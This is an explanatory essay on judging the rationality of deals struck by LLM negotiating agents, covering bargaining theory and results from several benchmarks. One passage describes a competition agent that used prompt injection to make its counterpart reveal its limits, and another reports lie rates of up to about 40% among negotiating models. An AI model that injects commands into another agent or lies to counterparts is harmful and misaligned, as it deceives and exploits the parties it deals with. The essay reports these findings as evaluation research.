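# Judging whether the deals proposed by negotiating AI agents are rational

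## What does it mean for a negotiated proposal to be rational?

A negotiating AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to bargain for a person or a firm, its principal. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, describe AI agents in general as software that pursues a human principal's goals in digital environments, with tasks that include search, negotiation and transacting. The principal tells the agent what to buy or sell, which limits to respect, and perhaps what tone to take. The agent and its counterpart then exchange messages and offers until one side accepts or the talks break down.

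Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a small real-world example of AI agents negotiating for people. In December 2025 the company had its model Claude interview 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, used the answers to write a custom prompt for each person's agent, and put the agents into a marketplace on Slack. In the run that counted, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. No agent asked its human for approval.

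It is hard to judge whether a deal is rational because the word can mean several things, which bargaining theory keeps separate. A deal may be impossible to carry out, leave one party worse off than walking away, be worse for both than another possible deal, create little total value, or give most of the value to one side. Each of these faults has its own test, since a proposal can have one fault without the others.

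### An example with two goods

Two agents have to divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. The first agent values A at 2 a unit and B at 1 a unit; the second values A at 1 and B at 2. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, set this task for language-model agents. Suppose that if the talks fail, neither gets anything. Write *a* for the units of A that go to the first agent and *b* for the units of B that go to the first agent. The utilities (numbers for how much an outcome is worth to each party) are then:

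- u₁ = 2a + b
- u₂ = (100 − a) + 2(100 − b) = 300 − a − 2b

An even split of both goods gives each agent 150. Giving all of A to the first agent and all of B to the second gives each 200. Giving both goods to the first agent gives it 300 and the second agent 0.

Numbers of this kind have no natural zero or unit. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), a founding paper of the modern theory, sets the zero at the outcome in which the two parties do not cooperate and leaves the choice of unit open. So it always makes sense to compare the first agent's 150 with its own 200, but adding its 150 to the second agent's 150 makes sense only if both numbers are in a common unit, usually money. The example assumes a common unit.

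### Feasible and individually rational

A proposal x is feasible if it belongs to the set F of outcomes that the parties can carry out. In the example, a proposal that gives each agent 60 units of A is infeasible because there are only 100.

Feasibility is harder to judge when a contract runs over time and its outcome depends on chance. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) simulate a catering contract under which prices move, food spoils and deliveries go missing. They translate the written contract into a condition C on the whole course of events, and count the contract as satisfiable if P(C holds) ≥ 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerance and the probability assumes that each party complies as long as the other does. The same promise to deliver a fixed number of meals every week may be satisfiable when supplies are steady but not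 when they are unsteady.

A feasible proposal is individually rational if it leaves no party worse off than no deal:

uᵢ(x) ≥ dᵢ for every party i,

where dᵢ is what party i gets without a deal. When a buyer and a seller haggle over a single price p, this condition marks out a range. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, write the buyer's utility as r_buyer − p and the seller's as p − r_seller, where each r is a reservation value, the worst price that the party should accept. Both utilities are at least zero exactly when p lies between r_seller and r_buyer. Negotiators call that range the zone of possible agreement. If the seller needs at least 60 and the buyer can pay at most 100, any price from 60 to 100 will do, and the width of the zone, 40, is the surplus that the two have to share. If the seller needs 100 and the buyer can pay only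 60, there is no such price and the right outcome is no deal.

With a no-deal value of zero, every division of the two goods is individually rational. This includes giving everything to the first agent, because the second agent ends with nothing, as it would without a deal. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, uses a stricter form that requires both parties to gain, and this division does not meet that requirement.

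Now suppose the first agent's principal already has another offer worth 160. The even split is worth 150 to that principal, so it is no longer individually rational, even though its terms have not changed. The other side often cannot see such an alternative.

### Efficient, and large in total

A feasible proposal x is Pareto-efficient if no other feasible proposal y gives at least one party more utility and no party less. The even split is not efficient, because giving the first agent 75 units of A and no B, and the second agent the rest, keeps the first agent's utility at 150 and raises the second's from 150 to 225. Giving everything to the first agent is efficient, since moving any unit to the second agent lowers the first agent's utility. In general, a division of these goods is efficient when the first agent has all of A or the second has all of B.

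When price is the only term, the efficiency test rules out almost no proposals. Every price in the zone of possible agreement is efficient, because changing the price only moves money from one party to the other. The test becomes useful when the parties bargain over several terms and care about them differently.

Roth describes Pareto efficiency as a requirement of collective rationality, and notes that it neither implies individual rationality nor follows from it. In the example, the even split is individually rational but inefficient when there is no outside offer. With the outside offer of 160, giving everything to the second agent is efficient but not individually rational, because the first agent would get far more by walking away.

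Joint surplus is the sum of the parties' gains over no deal:

W(x) = (u₁(x) − d₁) + (u₂(x) − d₂).

If failing to reach a deal is worth zero to both agents, W equals 300 + a − b in the example. Its maximum is 400, reached when all of A goes to the first agent and all of B to the second. Albayaydh and Zhao divide the total value of a deal by this maximum to get the efficiency ratio. The even split scores 300/400, or 75%. Giving everything to the first agent also scores 75%, although it is Pareto-efficient and the even split is not. A deal fails the Pareto test only if some change would help one agent without hurting the other, whereas the total value rises whenever one agent gains more than the other loses.

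Money closes that gap, because the second agent can offer to pay 150 for all of B. The first agent then has 200 from A plus 150 in cash, and the second has 200 from B minus the 150 it paid, so they end at 350 and 50 instead of 300 and 0. Both are better off, so giving everything to the first agent is not efficient when side payments are possible. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) build their benchmark AgenticPay on deals of this kind, where a buyer and a seller settle a price together with terms such as delivery time or length of lease. The price is subtracted from the buyer's utility and added to the seller's, so it cancels from the sum, and only the other terms can make the total larger. A deal between one buyer and one seller is then Pareto-efficient exactly when it reaches the maximum joint surplus, so a single calculation covers both tests, which it does not in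 pure barter.

### Fair in its division

The best-known way of singling out one deal as fair is the Nash bargaining solution. It picks the feasible deal with the largest Nash product, the product of the two parties' gains:

N(x) = (u₁(x) − d₁)(u₂(x) − d₂), with neither gain below zero.

Nash started with conditions that a sensible method of choosing a deal should meet, which Roth restates as four. The choice should not depend on the units used to measure either party's utility. Removing deals that the method did not pick should not change the choice. If the situation is symmetric between the parties, they should gain equally. The chosen deal should also be efficient. Nash proved that maximising the product of the parties' gains is the only method that meets all four conditions.

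We can rescale the utilities so that the deal with the largest product of utilities sits at (1, 1). No available deal can then have utilities summing to more than 2, because a lottery between such a deal and (1, 1) could reach a product above 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a symmetric region with one edge along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Symmetry and efficiency leave (1, 1) as the only possible choice in that region, and restricting the region to the available deals does not change that choice.

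Albayaydh and Zhao list another standard, envy-freeness, which requires each party to value its own share at least as highly as the other party's. The table adds a fourth division of the two goods, in which the first agent gets all of A and half of B. All four divisions are feasible, and reaching no deal is worth zero to both agents.

| Division | Utilities | Individually rational | Pareto-efficient | Joint surplus | Nash product | Envy-free |
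|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each good to each agent | 150, 150 | yes | no | 300 | 22,500 | yes |
| All A to the first, all B to the second | 200, 200 | yes | yes | 400 | 40,000 | yes |
| All A and half of B to the first | 250, 100 | yes | yes | 350 | 25,000 | no |
| Everything to the first | 300, 0 | yes, but the second gains nothing | yes | 300 | 0 | no |

The lopsided third division has a higher Nash product than the equal first one. The product rises with both the total value of a deal and how equally that value is divided, so a low product alone does not show whether a deal wasted value or divided it unequally.

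The deal with the largest product of gains can also differ from the one with the largest sum. In Nash's barter example, Bill and Jack own nine small objects between them, and the solution is for Bill to trade a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a larger sum (18 against 17) but a smaller product (56).

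Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution. Their rule makes each party's gain proportional to the most it could have gained. A third rule simply equalises the gains. In the original example all three rules choose 200 each, but they choose different deals when the first agent's principal holds the outside offer worth 160. All of them then give the first agent the whole of A and some of B, which is 30 units under Nash's rule, about 38 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's and about 53 under equal gains. The second agent's utility is 140 under Nash's rule, about 123 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's and about 93 under equal gains. Even Nash's deal fails the envy test, since the second agent would value the first agent's share at 160, more than the 140 it gets from its own. Anyone who calls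 a deal unfair therefore has to name the standard they are using, and no standard is neutral. Efficiency is less open to dispute, at least once the utilities are settled.

Agents can fail on efficiency and fairness separately. Liu and colleagues ran five models through 160 negotiation tasks and found that the agreements captured on average between 57% and 67% of the maximum joint surplus, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the efficient frontier most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, but only 8.5% of its agreements were both near the frontier and reasonably even. GPT-5.4 came close in only 14.5% of cases, but nearly the same share as Sonnet's, 8.1%, met both criteria. The researchers could compute such precise scores because they wrote every party's values into the prompts themselves, but real principals rarely have a list of weights for what they value.

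People's sense of fairness is a weak substitute for calculating whether a deal is rational. In Project Deal, Anthropic estimated that its strong model Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $2.68 more than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of individual deals almost the same for both models, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale with a midpoint of 4.

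### Proposal, agreement and conduct

All of these tests apply to a set of terms, but a negotiation produces many sets of terms and at most one final agreement. Suppose the first agent opens by asking for all of A and 80 units of B, which would give utilities of 280 and 40. This proposal is feasible, individually rational and Pareto-efficient. It would be a poor final agreement for the second agent, but it may be a sensible opening request because the first agent expects to make concessions.

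Sajja and colleagues make a related distinction between global and local rationality. A globally rational negotiator searches all possible contracts for the best one that the other side would accept. A locally rational negotiator has a target that falls as the deadline approaches, accepts any offer that meets the current target, and otherwise proposes something just above it. Suppose the first agent's target starts at 280 and falls linearly to 0 over ten rounds. The agent rejects an even split worth 150 in round four, when its target is 168, but accepts it in round five, when its target is 140. Although each step follows a reasonable rule, the agreement leaves 100 of the available 400 unclaimed.

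Judging the final agreement also requires deciding how to treat delay. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, separately reports how often agents agree, how many rounds they take, what share of the greatest possible surplus they realise, and what share remains after a penalty for delay. It treats individually irrational contracts as a further reliability issue. An agreement rate alone would count harmful contracts together with good ones.

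An agent's conduct is its pattern of behaviour across one or more negotiations. Zhang and colleagues test it by having agents negotiate with a simulated counterpart whose reservation value and urgency the evaluators know but the agent does not. Where a deal is possible, they measure the average share of the zone of possible agreement that the agent captures, which is the product of how often it closes and the average share it gets when it does. An agent that always closes and takes 40% of the zone has the same average as one that closes four times in five and takes 50%, but they need different fixes.

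They also run episodes in which the zone of possible agreement is empty. An agent that walks away from one of these has acted correctly, though there is no agreement to score. They also count violations during the negotiation, such as offers that breach the agent's own reservation value. An agent might offer to sell at a loss in the second round, be refused by luck, and close at a good price in the sixth. The final agreement would pass every test, and only the record of the negotiation would show that the agent is unsafe to use again.

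Sajja and colleagues value a contract on the assumption that each side complies as long as the other does. They point out that without penalties, reputation or repeated dealings, a party may do better by breaking its word, even when both would gain if both kept it. A contract can therefore be efficient and individually rational on paper while one party has an incentive to breach it.

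## Does skilful negotiation talk show that the proposals are sound?

A principal can read the conversation but seldom has the numbers needed to score the deal, such as the other side's limits or exact weights for the principal's own wishes. An agent that asks good questions, acknowledges the other side's concerns, gives reasons for its offers and closes the talks on friendly terms looks like a competent negotiator, so the principal may assume that the deal it proposes is good too. Large companies could already be making this assumption, since Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale, according to a press release from MIT Sloan (2026).

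When people negotiate, skilful talk is some evidence that their proposals are sound. A buyer who can explain what a supplier cares about has usually thought about what to ask for in return. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) accept that someone who can describe what matters in a task can often act on it too, but they argue that the two abilities may only partly match in language models. A model can write courteous, well-organised prose for any set of terms, so its prose is a poorer guide to whether the terms are sound than a person's would be.

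Several experiments measure the value of a deal separately from how fluently the agents talk and whether they agree. Fluency and agreement are generally weak evidence of a good deal. But current models rarely go beyond a limit stated in their instructions, and the best of them can negotiate about as well as trained people.

### Closing a deal and getting value from it

When two language models bargain with each other, a good result for one may only mean that the other bargained badly. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, by replacing the counterpart with a fixed program. In each episode the program has a hidden reservation value, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The two sides exchange price offers for up to ten rounds.

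The program makes each new offer by giving up a fraction λ of the distance between its last price and its own limit r, plus some random noise:

pₖ = pₖ₋₁ − λ(pₖ₋₁ − r) + noise

Ignoring noise, a simulated seller with a limit of 60, an opening price of 100 and λ = 0.2 will ask for 92 next and then 85.6. Urgency raises λ and an aggressive stance lowers it. The program never goes past its own limit or takes back a concession. It accepts only offers within its limit, and is more likely to accept as the offer improves and as the deadline approaches.

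The program chooses a move before a language model, GPT-5.2, puts it into words. The acceptance rule depends on price, urgency, time and the pattern of the agent's concessions, but not on the wording of the agent's messages. An eloquent argument therefore doesn't help an agent unless it comes with a well-judged number. This lets TERMS-Bench measure the proposals separately from their wording, but it also means that agents get no credit for being persuasive.

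The episodes come in three kinds. In the first, the two limits leave room for a deal. In the second, they also leave room, but the program is under extra time pressure. In the third, no price suits both sides. Zhang and colleagues combined these with six styles of counterpart, both roles and both possible openers to make 1,800 episodes. Thirteen models and three very simple programs each played all of them. With every offer, the simple programs concede a fixed percentage of the remaining distance to their own limit. The table gives some of the results for episodes in which a deal was possible.

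| Agent | Deals closed | Share of the zone captured, counting failures as zero | Share captured when it closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 | 0.699 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.686 | 0.721 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.639 | 0.641 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 | 0.611 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.531 | 0.535 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.189 | 0.363 |
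| Program conceding 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Program conceding 1% | 92.2% | 0.273 | 0.296 |

Every model except GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model included for comparison, closed at least 95% of the possible deals. Eleven closed at least 97%, but the share they captured ranged from 0.522 to 0.694. If the seller's limit is 60 and the buyer's is 100, the lowest share means an average gain of about 21 per negotiation, and the highest about 28. Of these eleven, Doubao closed the most deals but captured the smallest share.

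The program that concedes 30% does no reasoning about its counterpart, yet it closes as many deals as Doubao. A high closing rate seems to require little more than a willingness to keep conceding. The frontier models all captured clearly more than this program, but the closing rate does not show how much more. Because the rules of the simulated counterpart are known, Zhang and colleagues could also compute the best possible policy against it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 came closest, at between 76% and 77% of that policy's result, and Doubao reached 57%.

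Invented prices might exaggerate such differences, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on eleven models using price histories for 831 Amazon products. The models ranked in nearly the same order as before, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and the gap between strong and weak models widened.

Agreement is just as easy to reach when the parties bargain over several terms. In AgenticPay, where the same model plays both sides, Liu and colleagues allowed 20 rounds. The models used between 3.2 and 6.6 on average, and only 0.6% to 8.2% of the negotiations ran out of time. Yet these are the same agreements that fell well short of the maximum joint surplus and came near the efficient frontier in about a fifth of cases at best. The benchmark's main score for a deal in round t is

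0.99ᵗ⁻¹ × (20 + 80 × 4 × r_b × r_s),

where r_b and r_s are the buyer's and the seller's gains as fractions of the maximum joint surplus. An immediate deal that realises all of the surplus and splits it evenly scores 100, and one that realises half of it and splits that evenly scores 40. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 42.3. Scores were lower still in markets with several buyers or sellers, where the average over all five models was 30.7, against 36.4 in talks between two parties.

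Part of this shortfall may come from the set-up. Liu and colleagues capped every response at 1,024 tokens (pieces of text, on average a little shorter than a word), which had to cover the agent's estimate of the other side, its message and its contract. This left little room to work through trade-offs. But Zhang and colleagues ran their models at the highest reasoning setting available, on the much simpler problem of negotiating a single price, and still found that closing a deal did not reliably mean profiting from it.

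Agents may also reach agreement so readily because they ask for little. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) summarises an experiment by Qian, Zhu and colleagues in which groups of people and groups of language models played bargaining games. The models made cautious proposals that the other models usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. The models' negotiations would look smoother in a transcript, but they produced about the same total surplus as the people's.

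### What manner does to a deal

TERMS-Bench can also test how agents respond to the other side's tone. Two of the simulated counterparts, Candid and Expressive, send messages whose tone reflects their true stance. They are matched with two others, Taciturn and Strategic respectively, whose messages give no such information. An agent that reads tone well should do better against Candid and Expressive than against their matches, and an agent that cannot read tone should do no worse, since it can ignore the tone and look at the prices.

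All thirteen models did worse, by amounts ranging from 0.009 of the zone for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. For nine of the models, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to over-reaction, with warm messages leading agents to concede too much and messages that applied pressure making their play brittle. The stress tests fit that account. Most models got their worst results against an adversarial counterpart that bargains hard and sends pressuring messages, while a counterpart with noisy prices and weak signals hurt them much less.

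Attentiveness to tone helps make a negotiation transcript read well. Here it cost money, and the model that captured the most surplus overall was among those that lost the most from it. The size of the loss depends on what other information the agent has. With the Amazon products, where agents could see the item and its usual price range, the loss shrank for all eleven models, by a median of 0.04. A firm whose agent buys catalogue goods probably has less to fear from a friendly supplier than one whose agent buys a bespoke service.

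Sensitivity to tone is an old weakness. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, introduced NegotiationArena, an early platform for such experiments, and found that an agent could raise its payoff by 20% against the standard GPT-4 by pretending to be desperate. The models of that time also made cruder mistakes. In about a fifth of its buying and selling games, GPT-3.5 mistook the production cost of 40 for the price it should sell at, although its task was to get as much as possible. Models have mostly stopped making such mistakes, but they still respond to tone.

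A warm manner appears to help the agent that adopts it, as we would expect if agents respond to tone. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran over 180,000 negotiations between agents whose prompts were written by competition participants from more than 50 countries. The language model GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth was associated with better results on all the main measures. In the transcripts, gratitude, positive language and questions were associated with reaching deals and with more valuable deals, while long conversations were associated with impasse. Dominant agents earned more points when they reached a deal, but they and their counterparts created less value together.

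This is the best evidence that an agent's manner is related to its results, and a principal with no other information should probably prefer a warm, inquisitive agent to a curt one. But it does not show that a pleasant conversation ends in sound terms. The competition ranked agents against one another, so an agent could come near the top with deals that left a lot of value unclaimed. The link is also a correlation across prompts, and someone who writes a warm prompt may also write a better one in other ways.

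Negotiation talk can look like textbook technique while relying on information obtained by a trick. Among the entries, the agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, meaning that it hid commands in its messages which the receiving model followed as if they were its own instructions. These commands made the counterpart reveal what it was prepared to offer. Whenever the counterpart later proposed anything worse, the agent asked "how am I supposed to do that?", a question recommended by the negotiation writer Chris Voss. The counterparts' ratings of the experience put this agent in the bottom 4% of the field.

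The best all-round entry instead used a prompt that required the agent to prepare privately before talking, by putting numbers on the importance of each item, setting an acceptable price range and a walk-away point, estimating the other side's priorities and comparing possible strategies. It closed 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, the 93rd for claiming it and the 97th for the satisfaction of its counterparts. Results from a single prompt cannot show which of its instructions made the difference, but calculation is the obvious candidate. The prompt also had safeguards to keep that calculation from the other side, so a reader of the messages would have seen very little of it.

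### Knowing what the other side wants

Agents may leave value unclaimed because they misjudge their counterparts. If so, giving them correct information should fix the problem, and two of the research groups tried this.

Zhang and colleagues ran their agents under three conditions. In the base condition, the agent had to infer the counterpart's hidden characteristics from its prices and messages. In the second, the agent also received the exact probabilities that a perfect statistician would assign to those characteristics after each round. In the third, it received the true values. They then divided the gap between the agent's base result and the computed best policy into the part that the correct probabilities closed, the further part that the true values closed, and the part that remained.

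- For Claude Opus 4.7, correct probabilities closed only 1% of the gap. The truth closed another 130%, which means that the fully informed model did better than the reference policy (the researchers had computed that policy on a simplified grid).
- For Grok 4.20 the probabilities closed 18% and the truth the remaining 82%.
- For Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were 18% and 53%, and 29% remained.
- For GPT-4o-mini the probabilities made matters slightly worse, and 98% of the gap remained even when it had the truth.

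So the strong models can exploit the other side's limit when they know it exactly. An agent that learns that the seller's limit is 60 only has to hold out for a price close to 60. The models do much worse when they know only that the limit is probably between 55 and 70, which is about as much as a negotiator can usually hope to know. Accurate estimates also don't go with good results. Grok 4.20 reported the most accurate beliefs about its counterparts of all thirteen models but captured a middling 0.601 of the zone. The frontier models' estimates didn't improve over the ten rounds, and in some cases got worse, although every round brought a new offer to learn from.

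Cosentino and colleagues studied a more complex negotiation, a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery time, model, colour and warranty. The language model Qwen3-235B played both sides. Each agent had private weights for the terms, and the researchers rescaled its utility so that 0 was its walk-away point and 1 was its ideal contract. In some conditions, an agent's prompt included a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Each condition had 100 trials.

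| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer gained and the seller lost. The seller's loss of 0.044 could be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of nearly 0.02, but the results almost rule out a benefit to the seller. The failures to agree are also striking, because Cosentino and colleagues set each side's walk-away value at its worst permitted contract, so almost any deal would have been better for both than none.

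The agents had understood the information perfectly well. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract beliefs from the agents' written reasoning, and by the middle of the negotiation the informed agents' beliefs about the other side's main priorities were more than 70% accurate. To find out what went wrong after that, the researchers looked at every turn in which an agent moved its offer towards something it believed the other side wanted, and calculated

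g = (1/K) Σ sign(θₖ) Δₖ,

where the sum runs over the agent's own K most important terms, θₖ is the weight of a term and Δₖ is the change in what the agent offered on it. A seller that adds an extended warranty and raises the price in the same offer has a positive g if price is among its priorities. A seller that just adds the warranty does not. On such turns g was typically close to zero or negative, so the agents were giving things away without asking for anything they cared about in return. The size of the giveaway shows in the final contracts. When the two sides wanted different options on a term such as the model or the warranty, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. A seller that gave way on the model or the interior got no more for the car than one that had prevailed, the average difference being under $1,000.

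In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price followed the first price that anyone mentioned and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. In an efficient bargain these priorities would matter a great deal, because a party that cares little about price can trade it for something else. Bianchi and colleagues had already observed this anchoring on the first offer in 2024. *LLM Rationalis?*, which compares people with four language models, reports that the models fix on the extremes of the zone of possible agreement whatever their leverage, while people adapt to the situation. The paper also reports that better models do not bargain better. TERMS-Bench only partly supports this. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4, and GPT-4o-mini did far worse than the rest.

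Cosentino and colleagues then tried to fix the problem with a template that required an agent, before each offer, to name something it would concede, something it wanted in return, and a concrete package combining them. This is close to a direct test of whether more skilful talk leads to better deals. Individual turns looked more strategic, but the deals were no more efficient. For informed agents, the average distance to the nearest efficient contract was 0.053 without the template and 0.058 with it. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. In the transcript the researchers discuss, each side proposes a sensible package, but the two packages conflict. Anyone judging by the conversations alone would probably have preferred the agents with the template.

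Written reasoning does sometimes improve results. The standard AgenticPay agent writes down an estimate of its opponent's limit and tactics before every message. When Liu and colleagues removed this step from Qwen3-VL-32B, its score fell from 30.9 to 27.4 in two-party talks and from 23.2 to 17.5 in larger markets. The car experiment used one main model and a replication with DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025. Stronger models may well be better at using what they know to make trades.

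### Agents that hold their own against people

There is good evidence that some of the proposals are sound. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) set GPT-5 against students at the end of a negotiation course at an elite American business school. In a property sale where only the price was open, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus and the students 39.7%, over 68 negotiations. The model took the larger share both on its own and with scaffolding, which added steps to track the other side's aims and plan each round. The students also negotiated a job offer with seven terms, shortly after being coached on this type of case. They took 53.8% of the surplus, but the difference from GPT-5's share was not statistically significant over 40 negotiations.

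The students always played the seller in the property case, so part of GPT-5's advantage may come from playing the buyer. Buyers also came out ahead in the car experiment, where the same model played both sides, and in most of the pairings that Bianchi and colleagues tested. And 40 negotiations are too few to show that the two sides were equal rather than similar.

Zhu and colleagues also provide more direct evidence on whether the proposals were sound. In another negotiation over a job offer with several terms, they measured the joint surplus that two negotiators of the same kind created. Pairs of students averaged 0.874 on a normalised scale, and two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.960. Several other models did significantly worse than the students, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.800 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.754. With the scaffolding, no model did significantly worse than the students. So in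 a well-specified classroom case, the best models find trades that trained people miss.

That is hard to reconcile with AgenticPay, where newer models left a third or more of the joint surplus unclaimed. The two scales may not match exactly, and the cap on response length could explain some of the difference. The models may also have seen the PieArena cases in training, since Zhu and colleagues adapted them from well-known teaching materials. Until someone runs the same models on both sets of tasks, the safest conclusion is that strong models can create value across several terms but do not do so in every setting.

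PieArena also provides some of the clearest evidence that skilful talk doesn't show a proposal is sound. Zhu and colleagues checked the agents' calculations and found that accuracy tended to be either very high or very low. GPT-5.2 was right 100% of the time and GPT-5 99.6%, while Grok-3 was right 15.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 5.4%. Yet every model in the benchmark closed between 79% and 97% of its negotiations. An agent can evidently reach agreements even when nearly all its calculations are wrong, and its manner may not reveal the errors.

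Persuasive talk may also be false. Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40% and GPT-5.2 about 34%, compared with 11% for Grok-4. Lying was often more common when agents negotiated only a price, presumably because claims about costs or rival offers are then hard to check. For example, o4-mini-high's lie rate was 6.4% in cases with several terms and 46.8% in cases with only a price. Agents tended to take a larger share of the surplus when they lied more than their opponents, and a smaller share when they had a better reputation score than their opponents. Making a good impression on the other side is therefore weak evidence that an agent has served its own principal well.

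### Keeping to the principal's limit

The agents did best at the most basic requirement, which is not to accept a deal worse than no deal. A third of the TERMS-Bench episodes, 600 for each model, had no price that suited both sides. Twelve of the thirteen models never reached an agreement in these episodes, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so about once. These results don't support the common worry that language models will agree to anything to please the other side.

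The test is a little easier than it looks, because it catches only large breaches. Suppose the buyer agent must not pay more than 60 and the simulated seller never goes below 100. A deal can then happen only if the agent exceeds its limit by at least 40. A smaller breach, such as an offer of 70, appears only in Zhang and colleagues' separate count of violations, which also covers invalid moves and prices outside the permitted range. Seven models had no violations. The rate was 1.3% of episodes for GLM-5.1, 1.5% for Grok 4.20 and 2.1% for Qwen3.6-Plus, which a firm that runs thousands of negotiations would notice. GLM-5.1 also captured the largest share of the zone when it closed a deal, so skill at bargaining does not guarantee discipline. Doubao, by contrast, compromises quickly but holds firm when no acceptable deal exists.

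PieArena reports similar results. Its models respected their own walk-away value in 95% to 100% of cases, with ERNIE-4.5 scoring lowest. However, these figures describe a selected group, because Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and screened out those that failed to walk away from a hopeless negotiation.

Liu and colleagues ran a small test of whether AI sellers would accept a harmful clause if the price was good. A scripted buyer offered the full asking price but added a clause to the free text of the contract, such as a right to refunds for a hundred years or a rent frozen for life. Sellers running on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B consistently noticed the clause and refused. This is encouraging, although the clauses were extreme and the scripted buyer did not adapt.

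In all of these tests, the agent's instructions either stated what it must not accept or gave it the values it needed to work that out.

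## Can a deal be judged without knowing what the parties want?

Outside an experiment, an auditor usually sees only the terms of a deal and not what the parties value, but the same terms can be good or bad depending on what the parties want. Giving all of good A to the first agent and all of good B to the second was the best of the four divisions compared earlier. If A is bolts and B is nuts, and neither is any use without the other, this deal leaves both parties with nothing they can use. The even split, which looked wasteful before, now gives each party 50 working pairs, and no other division would help one without hurting the other.

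A sale at 70 is a gain for a seller whose minimum is 60 and a loss for one whose minimum is 80. A seller who needs cash by Friday may be right to take 70 even from a buyer who would have paid 100. Almost any deal is rational for some set of preferences, so a single deal is weak evidence of whether an agent acted rationally. A deal that wastes something, such as a contract that leaves 20 units of A to rot, is an exception, but only if we assume that somebody wanted those units.

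### Why watching the agent is not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that watching an agent for longer does not reveal what it wants without further assumptions. The paper is about inferring what people want from how they act, but its argument applies to any agent. It describes an agent by two things that an observer cannot see. The reward function R gives a number for how good each action is in each situation. The planner p turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy π, which is what the agent does in each situation, and looks for a planner and reward function such that p(R) = π.

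For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is trivial, because p can be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Suppose an agent keeps selling machines for 70 to buyers who would have paid 100. Here are four explanations:

- It wants high prices and bargains badly.
- It wants exactly the deals it makes, and is perfect at getting them.
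- It wants the opposite of those deals, and is perfectly bad at getting what it wants.
- It wants nothing and acts from habit.

All four predict the same behaviour in every situation, so more observation can't distinguish between them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy.

The paper's surprising result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists normally would, doesn't help. Simplicity here is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Running a planner on its reward function yields the policy, so a program that produces an explanation needs little more code to produce the policy too. Once the policy is available, the last three explanations on the list need only a few more lines, so they are never much longer than the shortest possible explanation. The sensible explanation, that the agent wants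 high prices and bargains badly, also has to specify which mistakes the agent makes and how large they are. Flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity cannot even distinguish an agent's goals from their opposite.

The authors prove that the odd explanations are short, assuming a programming language in which a few basic operations are short. They support the claim that the sensible explanation is longer with qualitative arguments, and they label it a conjecture. An observer who relies on simplicity needs the sensible explanation to be clearly shorter than the odd ones, and the proof makes that unlikely even without the conjecture.

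So the observer has to assume something about the agent. An observer who assumes perfect rationality will mistake every error for a preference, and will conclude that the seller that took 70 wanted 70. A milder assumption is that the agent usually picks the better action and sometimes slips at random. This accounts for random errors but not systematic ones. The agents in TERMS-Bench conceded too much to friendly counterparts, and an observer who assumed only random slips might conclude that their principals prefer to give friendly counterparts better terms.

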